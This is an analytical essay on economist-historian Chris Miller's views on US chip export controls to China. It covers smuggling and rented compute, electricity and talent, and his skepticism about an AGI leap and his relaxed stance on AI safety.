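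Sales of the H200 have also been small. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that about 40,000 had entered mainland China in the eleven months after Trump's decision. Days before that decision, Miller had warned the Senate that large-scale sales would undermine America's lead. Sales this small haven't been much of a test of his warning or of the argument for selling.

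### Five per cent of the chips, a fifth of the economy

In the same Senate statement, Miller cited median estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China's capacity to make chips below 7 nanometres would be less than 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027. China has about 20% of world GDP, so he called having only 5% of the world's AI compute "a major roadblock".

China can make fewer than five of these chips for every 100 the West can make. To match its one-fifth share of the world economy, it would need to make 25 of every 125, so its capacity would have to grow at least fivefold relative to the West's.

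But Miller moved from production capacity to compute as if they were the same. Capacity is what a country's factories can make in a year. The compute available to its companies comes from all the working chips they can use, including those imported in earlier years, smuggled in or rented abroad. Miller noted in the statement that Chinese tech firms were already training models in foreign data centres. He reasonably took this as a sign that they couldn't get enough chips at home, but it also means that factory output understates the compute they can use.

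Some evidence points the other way. SMIC uses much of its advanced capacity for phones. Huawei's AI chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, and the company imports most or all of its high-bandwidth memory.

Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably made up almost half of China's AI compute. If the other half came entirely from Chinese factories and was worth 5% of the West's compute, China's total would be about 10%, and legal imports would raise it further. This is a rough illustration, because it mixes one year's production with chips accumulated over several years. China's share of AI compute would probably still be below its share of the world economy, so Miller's conclusion still holds, but the gap is considerably smaller than his comparison implies.

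### How much smuggling matters

Miller told the Senate that Huawei relied on chips smuggled from Taiwan for "most or all its GPUs". He also said he saw no evidence of smuggling on a scale that affected the strategic balance. At first, these statements seem hard to reconcile.

TSMC made the Taiwanese chips for a shell company working with Huawei. Miller wrote in AI Frontiers that the shell company had illegally obtained more than 2 million by 2024. Rhodium Group reports that American officials put Huawei's own capacity for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while other estimates that include the TSMC supply reach 700,000 or more. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million of its newest chips by that point in the year. Huawei's chip count was therefore about 6% of Nvidia's without the Taiwanese chips and at least 19% with them.

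Miller's statements can be consistent if he meant that China was still far behind even after the smuggling, which was true. But the smuggling still mattered a lot, because it may have more than tripled the output of China's main AI chip company.

He also called it "implausible" that China could smuggle enough chips to build vast data centres, though he said he couldn't rule out a dramatic increase. He said some American chip companies had called smuggling a "losing proposition", but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

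The evidence since then is much less comfortable for him. Grunewald describes several cases:

- Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia at first couldn't find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.
- Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Some of these may also be among Megaspeed's purchases.
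- A Bangkok firm reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power. Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in that case.

Much of this is still allegation. But if the figure of 240,000 is roughly right, one network moved more AI chips into China than Huawei was expected to make in 2025, enough for very large data centres. The Nvidia chips were probably also better than Huawei's.

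Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described the testimony as his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had reached China through smuggling. The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not on what scale.

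Miller wrote in July 2025 that enforcement was much weaker than most observers had expected, and he told the Senate that it should improve. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief thinks that technology that checks a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and that the controls impose large costs on China even with today's leaks.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them. Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Heim had recommended renting over selling, because an American provider can cut off a customer who misuses the chips. Washington can't use that leverage as easily when a company like Megaspeed owns the chips.

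A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. CFR's *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* describes the rule as an attempt to close some of the gaps and says questions about enforcement remain. Mueller objects that controls on computing power can't work without covering ever more of the digital economy, and this rule is a good example. But without it, a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on chips it wasn't allowed to buy at home.

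The rule may also give Miller's 2023 prediction a fairer test. Chinese companies have so far been able to rent some of the chips they couldn't buy. If the rule stops that and their models still keep pace, it will be much harder to argue that the limits on AI chips just needed more time.

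## What does he think decides the AI race, and does he expect AGI?

Miller doubts that a single breakthrough will decide the AI race. He expects the gains to go, over many years, to whichever country uses AI most widely. In his December 2025 Senate statement, he named three inputs to AI leadership: computing power, electrical power and brain power. He put America well ahead in computing power and China ahead in electricity. He thought America still led in brain power, but that its edge was "deteriorating dangerously".

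He did not say how much each input matters. In a 2026 interview with the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, he called chips a necessary foundation that very few countries can produce, but he expected most of the money to come from the applications built on them.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 4% of American electricity in 2024, and the Department of Energy estimated that AI could raise this to 12% by 2028. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so average demand from data centres would rise from about 18 gigawatts to 55, or more if total consumption also grows. In Virginia, large data centres reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection, by which time an AI chip bought at the start of the wait would be badly outdated.

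China was expanding its power supply before the AI boom. In 2023 it added more than half of the world's new renewable capacity, and it is also building coal and nuclear plants. Miller cited analyses suggesting that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. Solar and wind farms can't run all the time, but 400 gigawatts is still far more than American data centres are likely to need in 2028.

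A data centre needs both chips and power, though. Miller said America already couldn't make full use of its chips because companies struggled to find electricity. China has plenty of power but not enough chips. Its power supply helps it run less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work, but can't replace the chips that Chinese factories are unable to make.

America's power shortage looks easier to fix than China's problem, which is having to reproduce some of the most complex machines ever built. Miller proposes faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, and quicker approval of data-centre connections, which the energy secretary had already asked regulators to provide. None of these steps requires a new invention.

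### Brain power and visas

For talent, Miller relied on a 2023 estimate of where the world's leading AI researchers come from and where they work. It found that 18% came from the United States and 42% worked there, while 47% came from China and 28% worked there. Among those at American universities, 38% were Chinese and 37% were American.

He concluded that around 40% of the top researchers from China worked in the United States. His own figures suggest the share was closer to a third, which is still a large transfer of talent to a rival. Of the world's top researchers, 42% worked in America and 47% came from China. Chinese researchers made up 38% of those at American universities. If that share held for all American employers, Chinese researchers in America were about 16% of the world total, or about a third of all those from China. The 40% figure looks more like the share working anywhere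 outside China.

Miller told the Senate that Chinese researchers had become much less likely to work in America. China discourages some of them from going abroad, the pandemic kept many students at home, and the US government has not made recruiting foreign experts a priority. China has also proposed a "K visa" to attract foreign engineers. These are good reasons to expect a decline, but he gave no later count to show how large it was.

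His main example was DeepSeek, whose R1 model sent technology shares down in January 2025. The press reported that training had cost only about $5 million. In EconoFact's *On the Economics, Geopolitics and Technological Challenges of AI* (2025), Miller said this figure left out most of the research and development. He thought the true cost was probably 10 to 100 times higher, or $50 million to $500 million, which is roughly what American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend. AI researchers had been talking about DeepSeek for months, so he had not expected others to be surprised.

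He also doubted that DeepSeek's low prices would last. He thought the company might be selling below cost to win market share, as Chinese solar-panel makers had done, and he took its limits on access as a sign that it couldn't sustain those prices.

He did take seriously who had built the model. He told the Senate that DeepSeek owed its success to teams of young researchers who couldn't study abroad during the pandemic and so stayed in China. The government had reportedly taken some employees' passports to keep them there. DeepSeek shows that researchers trained entirely in China can build a competitive model, though one company can't establish a national trend.

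Miller has recommended recruiting Chinese engineers since at least 2023, when he told Noahpinion that a visa programme aimed at chip workers from China "would be a win". He said America's ability to take its adversaries' "brightest minds" had been key to its success. By 2025 he was making the same argument about AI researchers and calling high-skilled immigration the easiest way for Congress to support American leadership. At Carnegie Mellon in February 2026, he described the movement of talent from China as "the greatest loss for China and greatest win for the US", according to Regan.

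The obvious worry is that some recruits might take secrets home. Miller discussed a related question in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded in December 2024. Lennart Heim wanted AI companies to guard their work much better, because a trained model is a file that someone can steal. Jordan Schneider replied that security clearances would make it harder to hire the best people, including those from China.

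Miller said he wasn't sure whether improvements in AI methods are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on know-how that people pick up on the job. His visa policy is much safer if they depend on know-how, because each researcher who leaves China then takes away know-how that it can't easily replace. If the improvements are more like recipes, one leak could give away the work of a whole team.

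### Why he doubts an "AGI threshold"

Miller told the Senate he was "skeptical that we are headed toward an AGI threshold", meaning a discontinuous leap in technology. Many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Miller's statement doesn't rule out AI reaching human ability gradually. He expected AI to transform the economy through many separate applications over many years.

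He bases this on the history of computing. If AI improves about as fast as computing has over the past half century, he told EconoFact, it should disrupt society no more than earlier computers did. He described AI as no more revolutionary than smartphones, PCs or mainframes "were in their day". People once expected cash machines to empty bank branches, he said, but banks now employ more people, who sell mortgages and other products. He made a similar point to Arm about VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet that many thought would destroy the accounting profession.

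Miller acknowledged that this argument depends on the pace of progress. Much faster progress would be harder for workers to absorb, though it would also create more wealth. He saw no sign of such rapid progress in the productivity statistics, but he pointed out that the effects of electricity and computers are also surprisingly hard to find in economic data. If so, the statistics can't tell us much about whether AI is unusual. A month earlier, he had admitted to Arm's chief executive that he could never have predicted the speed of progress since ChatGPT.

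Instead of a race for AGI, Miller describes a race in diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In The Generalist's *The Semiconductor Century with Chris Miller* (2025), he argued that diffusion is a better measure of a technology's impact than its capabilities. He told NeoFeed that free and open models already give countries such as Brazil access to AI. The hard part is getting companies and governments to change how they work, which happens slowly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby similarly said the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on who puts AI to work.

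It isn't obvious that America would win this kind of race. Miller told ChinaTalk that one could argue either way about whether America's political system or China's was better at putting innovation to use. When Schneider worried that teachers' unions and doctors would resist AI, Miller added that established companies might also resist new competitors.

At Carnegie Mellon, the economist Mark Kamlet asked Miller what winning would look like. Regan reports that Miller wanted America to deploy AI quickly, turn it into productivity growth and keep its companies at the forefront so that it could influence the rules. He also wanted it to adopt AI for defence and intelligence faster than its competitors while maintaining global stability. The race has no end point, since a country could achieve all of this and lose it a few years later. The last two aims may conflict, since rivals who see America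 rushing AI into its armed forces have a reason to rush too.

### Is China spending too little?

By December 2024 Miller had noticed that China wasn't behaving like a country in an all-out AI race. He told ChinaTalk that renting an AI chip reportedly cost less in China than in America, which is odd if chips are scarce there. Unlike Google and Microsoft, the big Chinese technology companies other than ByteDance had not steadily raised their spending on AI infrastructure since ChatGPT's release.

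Miller suggested that they might doubt the demand, fear that a chatbot would say something sensitive about Xi Jinping, or remember the government's earlier crackdown on technology firms. Beijing seemed to prefer robots and industrial AI to consumer products. He thought this was a mistake, because companies learn a lot about AI from consumers and business customers.

In August 2025 he also told ChinaTalk that SMIC was still using much of its most advanced production for phone chips. He argued that it would not do this if Beijing believed a race for AGI would define the future, and concluded that Xi didn't seem very "AI-pilled", or convinced of AI's overriding importance.

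That may be right, but China was also short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so SMIC could not simply have switched all its production to them. China's reluctance to buy American chips is weak evidence too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to pursue a fully self-reliant chip supply chain, which would discourage imports even if they cared a lot about AI.

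Xi may doubt that AGI is near, and Miller doubts it too. Miller thinks low spending hurts China mainly by leaving it with too few data centres to serve its companies and consumers. In December 2025 he told the Senate that leading Chinese technology companies were investing heavily in data centres, so his observation about flat spending may already have been out of date.

### Do export controls make sense without superintelligence?

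Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that decisions about chip exports depend largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applied the same test but reached a different conclusion from Sullivan's. If superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give America a permanent lead. If it isn't close, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market. The article favoured looser controls on the grounds that progress had stalled.

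Miller also doubts a sudden leap, but he still opposes large chip sales to China because his case for controls doesn't depend on AGI. He told ChinaTalk in August 2025 that America would lose political influence if it or other countries came to rely on Chinese models, applications and cloud services. A dominant position in these markets can last. In December 2024 he pointed out that three companies dominate cloud computing across most of the world outside China, helped by economies of scale. Newer models also use a lot of computing power to answer hard questions, so a chip shortage limits how many customers a country can serve as well as what it can train.

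But the gradual view makes the controls harder to justify, because a delay of a few years does little to decide a race that lasts for decades. Washington would have to keep the rules effective, and American companies would have to keep losing sales, while China developed its own technology. A long race is a stronger reason for controls on chipmaking machines, which China can't copy quickly, than for controls on AI chips, which soon become outdated.

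The purpose of the controls is also in question. In December 2024 Miller asked Heim whether they were becoming "more about productivity and less about discrete national security use cases". Eight months later he said that American strategy had not been to make China poorer. But he put productivity first in his Senate list of the ways AI will shape national power. If he is right, holding back Chinese AI also means holding back Chinese growth, whatever Washington intends. I don't see how a supporter of the gradual view can avoid this drawback.

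### What if AI speeds up AI research?

A leap could come from AI doing AI research. Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk in December 2024 that models were increasingly helping engineers with this work. If that help greatly sped up progress, it would count against both the Brookings claim that progress had stalled and Miller's assumption that AI would improve at computing's usual pace.

Progress could speed up without the sudden leap that he doubts. Suppose one advance takes a year and the next takes six months. If later advances also take six months each, progress is faster but still gradual. If each advance instead takes half as long as the one before, the third takes three months, and even an endless series would fit into two years. The two paths would look the same at first because they differ only from the third advance onward.

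We also couldn't infer much from faster research about how quickly hospitals, banks or factories will adopt AI, which is what Miller cares about most. But slow adoption in those industries is a poor reason to rule out a leap. An AI company can use its own models in its research without waiting for customers or most regulators, so the delays he describes have the least effect on AI research, which they would have to slow to prevent a leap.

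If Miller is wrong about a leap, his support for export controls becomes easier to defend. Heim also told ChinaTalk that a country with ten times the computing power could, in effect, put ten times as many AI "employees" to work on research. But if he is wrong, Miller's relaxed view of the dangers would be much harder to defend.

### What he says about AI safety

When EconoFact's host asked him in February 2025 about fears that AI could run amok, Miller said nobody could fully disprove apocalyptic scenarios, but people had learned to manage other dangerous technologies and had gone 70 years without using a nuclear weapon. He was much more worried that fixating on the worst case would slow AI down. He said safety was important, but quality was "even more important". He told NeoFeed in 2026 that moving too quickly had risks, but that losing AI's benefits still concerned him more than deploying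 risky systems.

The history of nuclear technology supports him less than he suggests. Governments restrained it with treaties, inspections and strict limits on who could obtain the materials, and they still had some very close calls. That history is a reason to think safety work can succeed, but it doesn't show that people are doing too much of it.

On bias, Miller told EconoFact that the choices people make in training inevitably shape a model's answers, and that a chatbot usually gives one answer, while a search engine gives ten results. He wanted models to compete and users to know when to distrust them.

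He has said much less about misuse. In December 2024 he noted broad agreement that nobody should build a cluster of AI chips "for nefarious purposes", but he didn't say what those purposes were. He told NeoFeed that drones increasingly decide where to fly and that some governments use AI to find tanks in satellite images. He presented both as existing military practices and proposed no limits on them.

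In his Senate statement and his EconoFact and NeoFeed interviews, Miller does not explain how developers might keep control of much more capable systems. He also does not discuss safety talks between Washington and Beijing, which is surprising for a historian of the Soviet Union, because the United States negotiated arms control with Moscow during the Cold War while restricting the technology the Soviets could buy.
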